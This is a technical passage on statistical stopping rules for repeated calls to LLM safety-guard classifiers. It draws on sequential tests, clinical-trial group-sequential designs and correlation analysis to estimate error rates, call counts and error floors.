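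ConSol also has a scheduling method that an operator could adopt unchanged. Before each round, it calculates the fewest further samples that could end the test and requests them all at once. Under the lead-of-four rule, a filter could send the first four calls in parallel without wasting any, since the test can't stop sooner. The 20/80 guard would finish 41% of items in that first round.

### Using a reward model to set the bets

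Wald's test has a further problem when the program picks the leading answer from the votes. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, built an SPRT that tests whether the current leader has a majority. It sets its two hypotheses from the first four samples, and when the leader changes, it discards the evidence and estimates the hypotheses again. Wald's proof assumes two fixed hypotheses and a single test, but here the data determine the hypotheses and each reset gives the program another chance to wrongly declare a majority. Singh and Chowdhury therefore describe this version as a heuristic.

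Their alternative, E-RWSC, starts a separate betting game for each answer when it first appears. A reward model, which scores the quality of each response, helps set the stakes. A poor reward model slows the test but can't invalidate the error bound, because the program fixes every stake before it reads the next answer. To allow for many answers, the method splits the permitted error, giving half to the first answer that appears, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on.

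Singh and Chowdhury compared several rules on 500 mathematics problems, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and allowing up to 512 samples per problem. In the table, the full vote weights each answer by its reward scores. The last two rows are the certificates described in the previous section.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward-weighted vote | 77.8% | 512 |
| ConSol | 74.8% | 12.3 |
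| Reward-guided SPRT | 76.4% | 18.1 |
| E-RWSC | 78.0% | 196.1 |
| CITE | 77.4% | 124.9 |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 77.4% | 217.8 |

E-RWSC used 16 times as many samples as ConSol and got 16 more problems right out of 500. Part of that gain may come from the reward model, which ConSol doesn't use.

E-RWSC's certified answers were correct 94.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% for CITE. But E-RWSC certified an answer on only 65.2% of problems, compared with 85.8% for CITE, so CITE's figure includes harder problems. E-RWSC limits how often it certifies an answer without a true majority, not how often it certifies an incorrect one. The default limit was 10%, and in tests at a range of limits the measured rate never exceeded 0.4%.

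A guard with two labels has little need for this method. At a 10% error bound, E-RWSC requires seven unanimous verdicts, while the plain mixture test requires five. E-RWSC needs more because the first verdict starts the betting but doesn't count as evidence, and because the program reserves half of the permitted error for other answers. A two-label guard could still use outside information to set its bets. For example, a classifier that takes little compute could score the message, and that score could set the first bets on the guard's verdicts. An inaccurate score would lead to extra calls but would not raise the rate of false certification.

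### Reading probabilities in place of labels

All the rules so far use only the final label from each call. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ASC-D, that uses the model's probability for each possible answer at the end of a chain and bets on those probabilities directly.

For a guard with two labels, let q be the probability of "unsafe" at the end of one chain. A bet of λ on "unsafe" multiplies the gambler's wealth by

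- 1 + λ or 1 − λ, if the program sees only the sampled label
- 1 + λ(2q − 1), if it sees q

The average multiplier is the same in both cases, so the error bound holds for either. The difference lies in how fast the wealth grows. Since the logarithm is a concave function, replacing a random multiplier with its average can only increase the average log-wealth:

ln(1 + λ(2q − 1)) ≥ q · ln(1 + λ) + (1 − q) · ln(1 − λ)

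There is also a simpler argument that probabilities never require more samples than labels when each method uses its best stopping rule. A program that knows q can draw a label from it and discard q, so it can use any stopping rule that works with labels.

The size of the gain depends on how the chains end. If every chain ends at 0 or 1, the probability and the label are the same thing and nothing changes. The largest gain comes when every chain ends with the same intermediate probability. In that case, the approximate number of calls needed for a 1% bound is:

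| Probability of "unsafe" | Gap between the two labels | Calls, using labels | Calls, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 229 | 26 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 920 | 49 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 23,000 | 233 |

Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of calls needed with labels, but only doubles it with probabilities. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, using probabilities instead of labels reduces the number of calls from order 1/gap² to, at best, order 1/gap.

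The test needs 49 identical readings of 0.55 to reach a decision because it makes no assumption about how the chains vary. If 91% of chains ended at 0.55 and the other 9% ended at 0, meaning certainly "safe", the average would be about 0.5. It takes dozens of readings to rule out a minority that is this small but could still change the decision.

Between the two extremes, when the gap is small, using probabilities multiplies the number of calls by approximately the average of (2q − 1)² across chains. If chains typically end with q near 0.2 or 0.8, this factor is about 0.36, which saves almost two thirds of the calls. If they end with q near 0.01 or 0.99, the factor is about 0.96, which saves about 4%.

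Huang and colleagues tested ASC-D on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions. They collected 256 chains per question from the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B and replayed them at random. On the 90 questions they compared, ASC-D needed 46.4% to 95.6% fewer chains than the best-established method based on labels. With the narrowest gaps, ASC-D needed 77 chains and the label-based method needed 1,733. ASC-D's answer accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

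Those savings come from tests in which the researchers artificially flattened the probabilities, dividing the final scores by temperatures between 4 and 32 to narrow the gaps. At the natural temperature of 1, with Llama-3.2-1B, ASC-D certified the right answer within 128 chains at 95% confidence 56.6% of the time, compared with 37.5% for CITE. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods were nearly tied, at 90.8% and 89.3%.

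The Qwen result is probably the better guide to reasoning guards. Reading q would save almost nothing for the guard Na tested, because nearly all its final scores were at zero or one. An operator should check the final scores on a sample of doubtful items before building a system that relies on them. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

A label-only guard has no chain, so q equals p(x) apart from rounding, and the operator has no reason to sample. The 49 calls in the table don't apply, because the operator knows the next reading will be almost the same. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reads two guards this way, comparing the scores of the two labels.

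The program must read the scores at the right position, though. One of those guards outputs two line breaks before its verdict, so reading the first position made it appear to block nothing when it actually blocked almost everything. The paper's remedy is to check that the two labels' probabilities sum to nearly one at the position the program reads.

### Tests that start from measured rates

ASC-D and the certificates are designed to identify the answer the model is most likely to give, whereas an SPRT with known rates is designed to identify the true answer, which is closer to what a filter needs. Two studies use an SPRT in this way.

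Li and colleagues numerically tested their two-model policy, which switches between specialists as the evidence changes, on a task similar to a safety classifier's. Eighteen language models judged whether solutions to university mathematics problems were right or wrong. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on right and wrong solutions, its price and its speed. At strict confidence levels, and when cost rose in proportion to waiting time, the policy cost only a few percent more than a near-optimal plan that could use all eighteen models.

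However, that test simulated the repeated answers by drawing each one independently, using the model's average accuracy. The simulation therefore misses cases where a real model misjudges a particular solution on nearly every call. The result supports the choice of models and the switching rule, but it doesn't show that repeated calls would reach the guaranteed error rate.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, ran an SPRT on live models. Three models from different companies debated each question in rounds, and after each round a judge model scored their agreement from 0 to 1. Morandi fitted one distribution to scores from debates that ended in a correct answer and another to scores from debates that ended in a wrong one, using 40 separate calibration questions per benchmark. The likelihood ratio of the two distributions determined when each debate stopped,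 with a limit of eight rounds.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one round and a vote | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K, SPRT | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| MMLU, one round and a vote | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU, SPRT | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K, the test cut calls by nearly three quarters compared with five rounds of debate. But a plain vote after one round used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate, so debating brought no benefit that the stopping rule could preserve.

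On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the test ran to its limit on 99.5% of questions. The judge's scores averaged 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one. The models agreed with each other whether or not they were correct, so the scores provided almost no evidence of correctness and the likelihood ratio hardly changed.

The same failure could affect a guard. If it returns "unsafe" about equally often on harmful and benign items of some kind, the SPRT will use the maximum number of calls on them without gaining useful information. An operator can detect this in advance by computing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two verdict rates on labeled items, which is why Morandi recommends the calibration step as a warning. However, 40 questions is a small sample for calibration. Models that are 99% accurate would give less than one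 wrong answer on average across 40 questions, so the distribution for wrong answers on GSM8K was probably estimated from very few debates.

Morandi also simulated correlated successive scores. With independent scores and 5% error targets, the actual error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%. They rose to 4.4% and 4.8% at a correlation of 0.4 between one round and the next, and to 6.5% and 7.2% at 0.6. The error rates stayed below 5% under moderate correlation because the overshoot had kept them well below target with independent scores. These figures apply to correlation that fades over successive rounds, which is milder than a bias that affects every call on an item equally.

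### An experiment on safety verdicts

One published experiment applies adaptive stopping to repeated safety verdicts. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label text as "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate", using criteria from a clinical suicide-risk scale. The model answered at temperature 0.7 with at most ten tokens, so it could write almost no reasoning. Uncertain items moved through three stages with different instructions, and any still uncertain went to a human.

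At each stage, the program kept a confidence interval for how often the model returned each label. It dropped a label once its interval lay entirely below the leading label's interval, and stopped when one label was left. If the calls ran out first, the program escalated the item. The procedure guarantees that, with high probability, the program never drops the model's most frequent label.

The main test used 161 human-labeled chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm. The table shows the results with a limit of 100 calls per stage. Both error rates exclude items sent to a human.

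| Method | Wrong flags | Missed unsafe items | Sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 15.9% | 28.3% | 2.5% |
| Three stages, one call each | 11.4% | 29.0% | 1.9% |
| Three stages, majority of five | 15.9% | 28.1% | 1.9% |
| Three stages, adaptive | 9.5% | 28.3% | 3.7% |

Karnam and Joshi describe this as a 40% reduction in wrong flags. The count fell from 7 of 44 safe items with one call to 4 of 42 with adaptive sampling, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The adaptive method also sent more items to a human, so some items that would have been wrongly flagged may have gone to human review instead. On a second dataset of 250 Reddit posts, wrong flags fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%.

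Extra calls did not reduce the misses on either dataset. On Reddit, every method that produced classifications missed the same five of 50 posts from a suicide forum. The paper attributes much of this to the labels. Two of the five posts explicitly deny suicidal intent, and another comes from someone asking how to help a friend or relative.

The adaptive method used between 77 and 89 calls per item on average, mostly because of its stopping rule. With a permitted error of 5%, the rule needs 24 observations per label before its intervals separate, even when every verdict is the same. The program also makes separate calls for each of the three labels, although one call provides information about all of them. A unanimous item therefore takes 72 calls. This is consistent with the experiment, in which a limit of 50 calls per stage sent every item to a human and a limit of 75 worked. The mixture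 test needs seven unanimous verdicts for a 5% bound, so these call counts are a poor guide to how many calls a more efficient rule would need.

Some guards adjust how long they reason before giving a single verdict. *RealGuard* (2026), for example, describes a guard that reasons in internal states and stops when the probability of an end marker passes a threshold. This rule doesn't control an error rate across repeated verdicts.

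No published study appears to have run an SPRT or an e-process on repeated verdicts from a dedicated guard model and measured wrong blocks and wrong allows against human labels. Such an experiment would need fairly little compute, because a researcher could collect 40 verdicts per item once, then replay them in random order under every stopping rule, much as Huang and colleagues did with their stored chains.

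## Testing in batches with group-sequential designs

The lead-of-four rule uses about half as many calls as a majority vote of 13, but it makes them one after another while the user waits. A majority vote can make all 13 calls at once. Parallel calls take as long as the slowest one, so a filter's delay depends mainly on the number of rounds, while its cost depends mainly on the total number of calls.

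ConSol's scheduling requests, in each round, only the fewest calls that could end the test. With this scheduling, the lead-of-four rule still averages 6.6 calls but only 2.05 rounds. But 26% of items need more than two rounds, and the number of rounds has no upper limit. A group-sequential design fixes the number of rounds and the size of each batch in advance, and checks the verdicts only after each batch is complete.

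### Boundaries from clinical trials

Group-sequential designs come from medicine, where a committee periodically reviews a trial's results and can end the trial early. Stopping early spares patients an inferior treatment, but each review is another chance of a false positive. In the late 1970s Stuart Pocock, and then Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, published stopping boundaries that keep the overall false positive rate at its target across a planned number of reviews, or looks.

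Both boundaries apply to a z-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the result lies from what the null hypothesis predicts. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the formulas. With K equally spaced looks, the trial stops at look k if z reaches

- c, for Pocock
- c · √(K/k), for O'Brien and Fleming

The constant c depends on the design, the target error rate and the number of looks. For five looks and a two-sided error rate of 5%, c is 2.41 for Pocock and 2.04 for O'Brien-Fleming.

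| Look | Pocock, z | Pocock, p-value | O'Brien-Fleming, z | O'Brien-Fleming, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares these with a simpler boundary named after Richard Peto, which requires a p-value below 0.1% at the first four looks and below 5% at the last.

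Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier, but a trial that reaches the final look must meet a significance threshold stricter than 5%, so it needs more data. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (2025) redesigned a real cancer trial with each boundary, and the design needed 702 patients with O'Brien-Fleming and 838 with Pocock. On the trial's actual results, the Pocock version would have stopped at the second look because the treatment had too little effect, while the O'Brien-Fleming version would have continued.

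O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, which are strict at early looks, slightly increase the maximum sample size. In simulated A/B tests with yes/no outcomes, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that these boundaries kept the error rate near 5%. With one interim look, they raised the maximum from 500 people per group to between 502 and 519.

An early look under an O'Brien-Fleming boundary may be almost useless. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) re-examines a sepsis trial that used these boundaries, with looks after one third and two thirds of the data. If the drug worked as well as hoped, the trial had a 1.9% chance of stopping at the first look. Moving the looks to 57% and 76% of the data raised that chance to 27.6%.

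### Spending the permitted error

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original boundaries assume that the looks are equally spaced. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction with the alpha-spending function, α(t). It sets how much of the permitted error the design may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in, rising from 0 at the start to α at the end. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, list the usual choices:

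- Pocock type: α(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t), where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2
- uniform: α(t) = α · t

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At each look, the analyst sets the boundary so that the extra chance of a false rejection equals the increase in α(t) since the previous look.

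The timing of the looks can change because the function depends only on how much data has arrived. In CORRECT, a trial of a colorectal cancer drug, the two interim looks were planned for after about 174 and 408 deaths. *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took place after 301 and 432. A filter's operator could also move a look when some calls time out and leave a batch incomplete. But the reason for moving it must be unrelated to the verdicts, and time-outs may be related to them if long reasoning chains tend to end in one particular label.

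Suppose the operator of the 20/80 guard plans five calls and then eight more if they are needed, with a 1% limit on wrong blocks. After the first round t is 5/13, and the three functions allow very different amounts of error:

| Spending function | Error allowed by the end of round one |
|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 0.003% |
| Uniform | 0.38% |
| Pocock type | 0.51% |

The error rates possible with five verdicts don't match these amounts exactly. A benign item draws five "unsafe" verdicts 0.032% of the time and at least four 0.67% of the time, and no cutoff gives a rate in between. Under the Pocock or uniform function, the filter may therefore block in round one only if all five verdicts are "unsafe", and it carries the unspent error forward. Under the O'Brien-Fleming function, even five "unsafe" verdicts are not enough, so the filter can't block anything until round two.

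### Stopping early to allow

Trials also stop for futility, when a treatment is unlikely to show a benefit. A filter's null hypothesis is that the message is benign, so stopping for futility means allowing the message early. Trial designers set this boundary with a beta-spending function, which divides up the permitted rate of missed effects in the same way. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes both spending functions, one for each boundary.

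A futility boundary reduces the average sample size most when the null hypothesis is true. In the 2025 paper by He and colleagues, adding one to Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming designs cut the average sample size under the null by at least a further 25.9%. It also raised the maximum sample size by up to 29.0% for Pocock and 14.6% for O'Brien-Fleming, because a trial that sometimes stops too soon needs more data to keep its power (its chance of detecting a real effect).

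The boundary also slightly lowers the rate of wrong blocks, since the filter can't later block an item it has already allowed. The designer can count on this reduction only if people follow the boundary strictly. Trial committees often want the freedom to continue a trial that has crossed it, in which case statisticians call the boundary non-binding and calculate alpha as if it did not exist. If a program applies the same rule to every message, the designer can treat the boundary as binding and use the lower error rate.

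### Why a few verdicts need exact calculation

The standard boundaries assume that the z-statistic is roughly normal, which is reasonable with hundreds of patients but a poor approximation with five verdicts. For a benign item under the 20/80 guard, the number of "unsafe" verdicts in five calls has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.89, so four "unsafe" verdicts are 3.35 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal approximation, the probability of four or more is 0.04%. The true probability is 0.67%, about seventeen times as high. The usual continuity correction, which measures from 3.5 instead of 4, gives 0.26%, still less than half the true value.

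The O'Brien-Fleming table fails differently because it requires a z of 4.56 at the first of five looks, and even five "unsafe" verdicts out of five give only 4.47. Sokolova and Sokolov doubt the normal approximation even with 20 patients per group, particularly when the response rate is near 0 or 1, as a good guard's verdict probabilities are.

Exact calculation is easy, because there are so few possible outcomes. Let f_k(s) be the probability that the program reaches round k and then has s "unsafe" verdicts in total, on an item with verdict probability p. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the batch sizes, then

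f₁(s) = C(n₁, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(n₁ − s)

f_(k+1)(s) = Σ f_k(j) · C(m, s − j) · p^(s − j) · (1 − p)^(m − s + j), where m = n_(k+1)

The sum includes only the totals j at which the program continued after round k. Adding f_k(s) over the totals that lead to a block gives the probability of a block in round k. Adding these probabilities over all rounds gives alpha when p = 0.2. The same calculation for totals that lead to an allow gives beta when p = 0.8. The operator can do this in a spreadsheet, trying every boundary and keeping the best. For larger problems with yes/no data, Ham and colleagues cite earlier work by Silva and colleagues that finds the optimal boundary exactly by linear programming.

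### Two-round designs for the 20/80 guard

Take the plan of five calls followed by eight more if needed. In the four-of-five design, the program stops after round one if at least four of the five verdicts agree. Otherwise it makes the eight further calls and goes with the majority of all 13. For a benign item, the recursion runs as follows:

1. Four or five of the first five verdicts are "unsafe" with probability 0.67%, and the program wrongly blocks the item.
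2. Two are "unsafe" with probability 20.5%. Reaching seven in total then takes at least five of the next eight, which has a probability of 1.04%.
3. Three are "unsafe" with probability 5.1%. Reaching seven then takes at least four of the next eight, which has a probability of 5.6%.

The total is 0.67% + 20.5% × 1.04% + 5.1% × 5.6% = 1.17%. By symmetry, the rate of wrong allows is also 1.17%. The program runs the second round on 25.6% of items, so it makes an average of 5 + 8 × 0.256 = 7.05 calls per item.

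A more cautious version stops after round one only if all five verdicts agree. Its error rate is 0.71%, almost exactly the same as always making 13 calls, but 67% of items need a second round, so it averages 10.4 calls per item.

| Rule | Error rate | Average calls | Average rounds | Most rounds | Average calls at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fixed calls | 0.70% | 13 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 5 + 8, stop if four of five agree | 1.17% | 7.05 | 1.26 | 2 | 10 |
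| 5 + 8, stop if all five agree | 0.71% | 10.4 | 1.67 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 7 + 6, stop if five of seven agree | 0.95% | 7.9 | 1.14 | 2 | 10.3 |
| Lead of four, one call at a time | 0.39% | 6.6 | 6.6 | no limit | 16 |
| Lead of four, in batches | 0.39% | 6.6 | 2.05 | no limit | 16 |

The four-of-five design narrowly misses a 1% error target, and requiring unanimity meets it but takes more calls than necessary. A better design starts with seven calls and stops if at least five agree. It finishes 86% of items in one round and keeps the error just below 1%. Among two-round designs that treat "safe" and "unsafe" alike and end in a majority of 13, no other meets the target with fewer calls on average. Its interim look comes after seven of the 13 calls, or 54% of the way through. In the normal-theory calculations of the 2026 paper by He and colleagues, the best place for a single interim look is also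 near the middle, at 51% or 55% depending on the power required.

The seven-plus-six design uses 40% less computing than 13 parallel calls, but one user in seven waits for a second round. The lead-of-four rule uses even less computing and is more accurate, so an operator who can tolerate an occasional long wait should prefer it. It also wrongly blocks only 16.5% of doubtful benign items at p(x) = 0.4, while the two-round designs block 23% to 24%, about as many as a plain vote of 13.

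Sending the second batch before the first has come back would remove the extra wait but also most of the saving in calls. Clinical trials have the same problem when recruitment continues during a review. Anderson and Pedley (2026), in *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation using gsDesign*, work through a trial that would need 290 patients with a fixed design. With one interim analysis halfway and 75 more patients enrolled before its result is known, the trial still needs 283 patients on average if the treatment works as planned. For 74% of items in the four-of-five design, sending the second batch early would waste eight calls per item.

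The program also should not send all 13 calls together and treat the first five to return as round one. Those five would have the shortest reasoning chains, and short chains may produce one label more often than long chains do.

### When to spend the error

Ham and colleagues looked for the boundaries that make a test stop soonest when there is a real effect. Their method simulates thousands of possible data sets and uses an optimization program to choose the boundaries. In one example, with a 5% error rate and three looks at up to 100 observations, the optimal design used 4.49 of the five percentage points at the first look, compared with 2.26 for a Pocock-type spending function. The optimal design needed 38.2 observations on average, compared with 40.1 for Pocock and 50.2 for O'Brien-Fleming.

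The result depends heavily on the set-up. Ham and colleagues effectively removed the limit on missed effects, and their example has far more data than it needs, since a single test of all 100 observations would find the effect more than 99.9% of the time. The last look therefore needs hardly any of the error budget.

In their 2026 paper, He and colleagues keep a power requirement and let the maximum sample size vary, and their optimum is much less extreme. For two- and three-look designs, the best boundary spends the error slightly faster than uniformly at 90% power and slightly slower at 80%.

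Trial statisticians usually limit early error spending for a different reason. As He and colleagues explain, early results rest on little data, so a lenient early boundary risks stopping a trial on an unstable estimate. They therefore rule out designs that spend error faster than uniformly. In the two- and three-look designs they checked, this restriction raised the average sample size by at most 0.12% of the fixed sample size.

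Full O'Brien-Fleming caution costs more. He and colleagues redesigned the CORRECT trial with six looks, counting the final one:

| Boundary | Average deaths needed if the drug works | Maximum deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, no faster than uniform | 382 | 652 |
| Pocock | 383 | 684 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 416 | 587 |

These designs minimize the sample size when the treatment works, which for a filter corresponds to a harmful message. Most messages are benign, so most of a filter's sampling cost arises when the null hypothesis is true. A filter should therefore spend beta early instead of copying these designs directly.

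With the 20/80 guard, benign messages would take 12.95 calls on average instead of 7.05 if the four-of-five design could block early but not allow early. Suppose instead that the program still allows after round one on zero or one "unsafe" verdicts, but blocks at that point only if all five are "unsafe". Benign messages then take 7.10 calls on average. The rate of wrong blocks falls from 1.17% to 0.66%, while the rate of wrong allows rises from 1.17% to 1.22%. Harmful messages take more calls than before, 10.3 on average. If 1% of messages are harmful, the average over all traffic is 7.13 calls.

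### How many rounds are worth having

Each additional interim look reduces the average sample size by less than the one before. In the 2026 calculations by He and colleagues, for 90% power, one look cuts the average sample size by 22% compared with a fixed design when the treatment works. Two looks cut it by 28%, three by 31% and six by 34%. In the 2025 paper, which kept the standard boundaries and optimized only the timing, each look after the third saved at most another 1.8%.

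The same thing happens with only a few verdicts. In the next table, the program stops when one verdict leads by four, but it checks the lead only at certain points. If it hasn't stopped by call 13, it goes with the majority.

| Checks after call | Error rate | Average calls | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.70% | 13.0 | 1 |
| 6, 13 | 0.78% | 8.4 | 1.34 |
| 4, 8, 13 | 0.83% | 7.3 | 1.78 |
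| 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 13 | 0.87% | 6.4 | 2.24 |

The first interim check saves 4.6 calls, the second saves another 1.1, and the next three save a total of 0.9. Two or three rounds are probably enough for a filter that users are waiting on.

### Unplanned looks

A group-sequential design has more power than an e-process because it controls error only at its planned looks. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial simulations, with a 2.5% error limit and five looks, the group-sequential design detected the effect 87% of the time and the e-process 69%. The figures were nearly the same with five looks at random times, but only because the simulation recalculated the group-sequential boundary for each schedule.

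Their finding that the e-process performs better under continuous monitoring is doubtful. The group-sequential boundary in that test had an actual error rate of 4.3% and detected the effect only 10% of the time, which suggests that the calibration had failed. One possible cause is the normal approximation, since checking after every pair of patients means the first z-statistics use data from only one or two people per group. Under standard theory for continuous monitoring, the final O'Brien-Fleming cutoff is about 2.24 and the power for this effect is about 86%. A group-sequential design can therefore work with very frequent looks if they are planned.

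The guarantee fails when somebody adds looks without adjusting the boundary. Suppose an engineer who wants faster answers changes the four-of-five design to decide after three verdicts if they all agree. The average number of calls falls from 7.05 to 5.8, but the error rate rises from 1.17% to 1.64% because the first three verdicts are all "unsafe" on 0.8% of benign items. The engineer could have predicted this by rerunning the recursion with the extra look, but recalculation can't correct for a look that someone adds because the verdicts so far seem promising.

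The lead-of-four rule's limit on wrong blocks would still hold with extra looks. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest running a group-sequential test and an e-process on the same data, using the group-sequential boundary to make decisions and the e-process as a record that stays valid if the schedule breaks down. In their simulations with a real effect and 20 looks, both tests rejected the null in 72% of trials. Only the group-sequential test rejected it in another 14%, and only the e-process did in 0.2%.

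## Errors that more samples of the same guard cannot remove

Repeated calls reveal only the verdict a guard returns most often on an item, which may be wrong. Every guard therefore has an error floor, a rate of mistakes that remains however many verdicts the operator collects.

### A floor of 3%

Suppose a guard returns "unsafe" on 5% of calls for most benign items, but on 90% of calls for an awkward 3% of them, such as innocent questions about household chemicals. A single call wrongly blocks

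0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.90 = 7.55% of benign items

| Rule | Wrong blocks, ordinary items | Wrong blocks, awkward items | Wrong blocks, all benign items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 5% | 90% | 7.55% |
| Majority of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% | 3.62% |
| Majority of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% | 3.09% |
| Majority of 13 | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 3.00% |
| Lead of four | 0.0008% | 99.98% | 3.00% |

Majority voting clears the ordinary benign items but wrongly flags the awkward ones slightly more often than a single call does, because the one call in ten that would pass them is usually outvoted. As the number of calls grows, the false positive rate approaches 3%, the share of benign items for which p(x), the probability that a single call flags the item, is above one half.

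A better stopping rule can't get below 3% without letting through more harmful items. The rule uses only the guard's verdicts, and a benign item with p(x) = 0.9 produces verdicts with the same probabilities as a harmful item with p(x) = 0.9. A rule that blocked only items with p(x) above 0.95 would allow those benign items, but it would also allow every harmful item with p(x) = 0.9.

Voting also makes it almost impossible for a user to get past the error by retrying. If a user sends an awkward question five times, it gets through at least once 41% of the time when a single call judges each attempt, but only 0.08% of the time under the lead-of-four rule.

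Extra calls can raise the total error. Suppose p(x) is 0.9 for 60% of harmful items and 0.4 for the rest. A single call misses 30% of harmful items, a majority of 13 misses 31%, the lead-of-four rule misses 33%, and unlimited voting misses 40%. The single call does best because it catches 40% of the items that the guard usually gets wrong, and voting catches fewer of them.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* proves the general version. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one by a margin γ, the chance that a vote of b samples comes out right is at most e^(−bγ²/2), which shrinks exponentially as b grows. In the paper's test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with nine samples per problem, a wrong answer outvoted the right one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On most of those problems, the right answer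 never appeared among the nine samples.

### Why alpha is not the error rate in traffic

Real traffic includes benign items whose p(x) is above the assumed rate, and the SPRT's alpha does not cover them. This guard's average "unsafe" rate on benign items is 7.55%, so an operator might think the 20% rate assumed for the 20/80 guard was cautious. Under that assumption, the lead-of-four rule should wrongly block at most 0.39% of benign items, but it blocks 3.0%. Raising the lead to five lowers the nominal error to 0.10% and requires more calls, but the actual rate stays at 3.0%.

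The likelihood ratio is wrong for the same reason. Under the test's assumptions, four "unsafe" verdicts in a row are 256 times as probable for a harmful item as for a benign one. If every harmful item has p(x) = 0.9, the true ratio is about 33, and more "unsafe" verdicts don't raise it, because the only benign items likely to keep receiving them also have p(x) = 0.9. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, the filter blocks about 100 harmful messages and 297 benign ones. Only 25% of blocked messages are then harmful, compared with 72% when every benign item has p(x) = 0.2.

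### What correlated calls are worth

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. Their answers resemble each other, so ten interviews in one home provide less information about the town than ten interviews in ten homes. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (November 2026) apply the statistics of such clustered data to repeated language-model answers.

Their model draws a hidden variable Z, the latent state, once per unit. A unit can be an item or a stretch of reasoning that several answers share. Given Z, the calls are independent. Each call scores +1 if it returns a chosen candidate answer and −1 if it doesn't, and μ(Z) is the average score for that unit. When the candidate is "unsafe" and the unit is an item, μ(Z) = 2p(x) − 1. Averaging μ(Z) over all units gives θ.

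The scores vary for two reasons. Units differ from one another, which contributes a variance σ_B², and calls within a unit differ, which contributes an average variance σ_W². The share of the total that lies between units is the intraclass correlation:

ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²)

It is also the correlation between any two calls on the same unit. The mean of n calls on one unit has variance σ_B² + σ_W²/n, and extra calls shrink only the second term. As an estimate of θ, those n calls are worth

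n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent calls, a number called the effective sample size. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher.

The guard with the 3% floor has ρ = 0.30 among benign items. Thirteen calls on one benign item therefore give as much information as 2.8 independent calls about how often the guard returns "unsafe" on benign items in general. A million calls on that item give as much as 3.3 independent calls, while one call on each of 13 different benign items gives as much as 13.

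### The realized and the population null

Correlation also means there are two null hypotheses to distinguish. The realized null is that μ(Z) ≤ 0 for the unit being tested, meaning the model doesn't favor the candidate on this item. The population null is that θ ≤ 0, meaning the model doesn't favor its candidates on average across items. When ρ is zero, every unit has the same μ(Z), so the two nulls are equivalent.

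A betting test of the kind used in anytime-valid certificates controls the error only for the realized null. Suppose the population null is true and the gambler stakes a fraction λ on each call. The average multiplier for the next bet is

1 + λ · E[ μ(Z) | verdicts so far ]

After a run of "unsafe" verdicts, the item is probably one on which the guard favors "unsafe". The conditional average is then positive even though θ is negative, so the bets are no longer fair. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe prove that, with a suitable mixture of bets, the chance of eventually crossing the threshold is at least π, the share of units with μ(Z) above zero. π does not depend on the permitted error. In a simulation with ρ = 0.09, π = 0.37 and a permitted error of 5%, the test wrongly rejected the realized null 0.5% of the time and the population null 32% of the time.

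They then measured ρ on math problems by drawing 30 answers per problem from Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 1. They used the first ten answers to choose the candidate and took the scores from the other twenty.

| | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 300 | 150 |
| Intraclass correlation ρ | 0.435 | 0.480 |
| Limit on effective sample size, 1/ρ | 2.3 | 2.1 |
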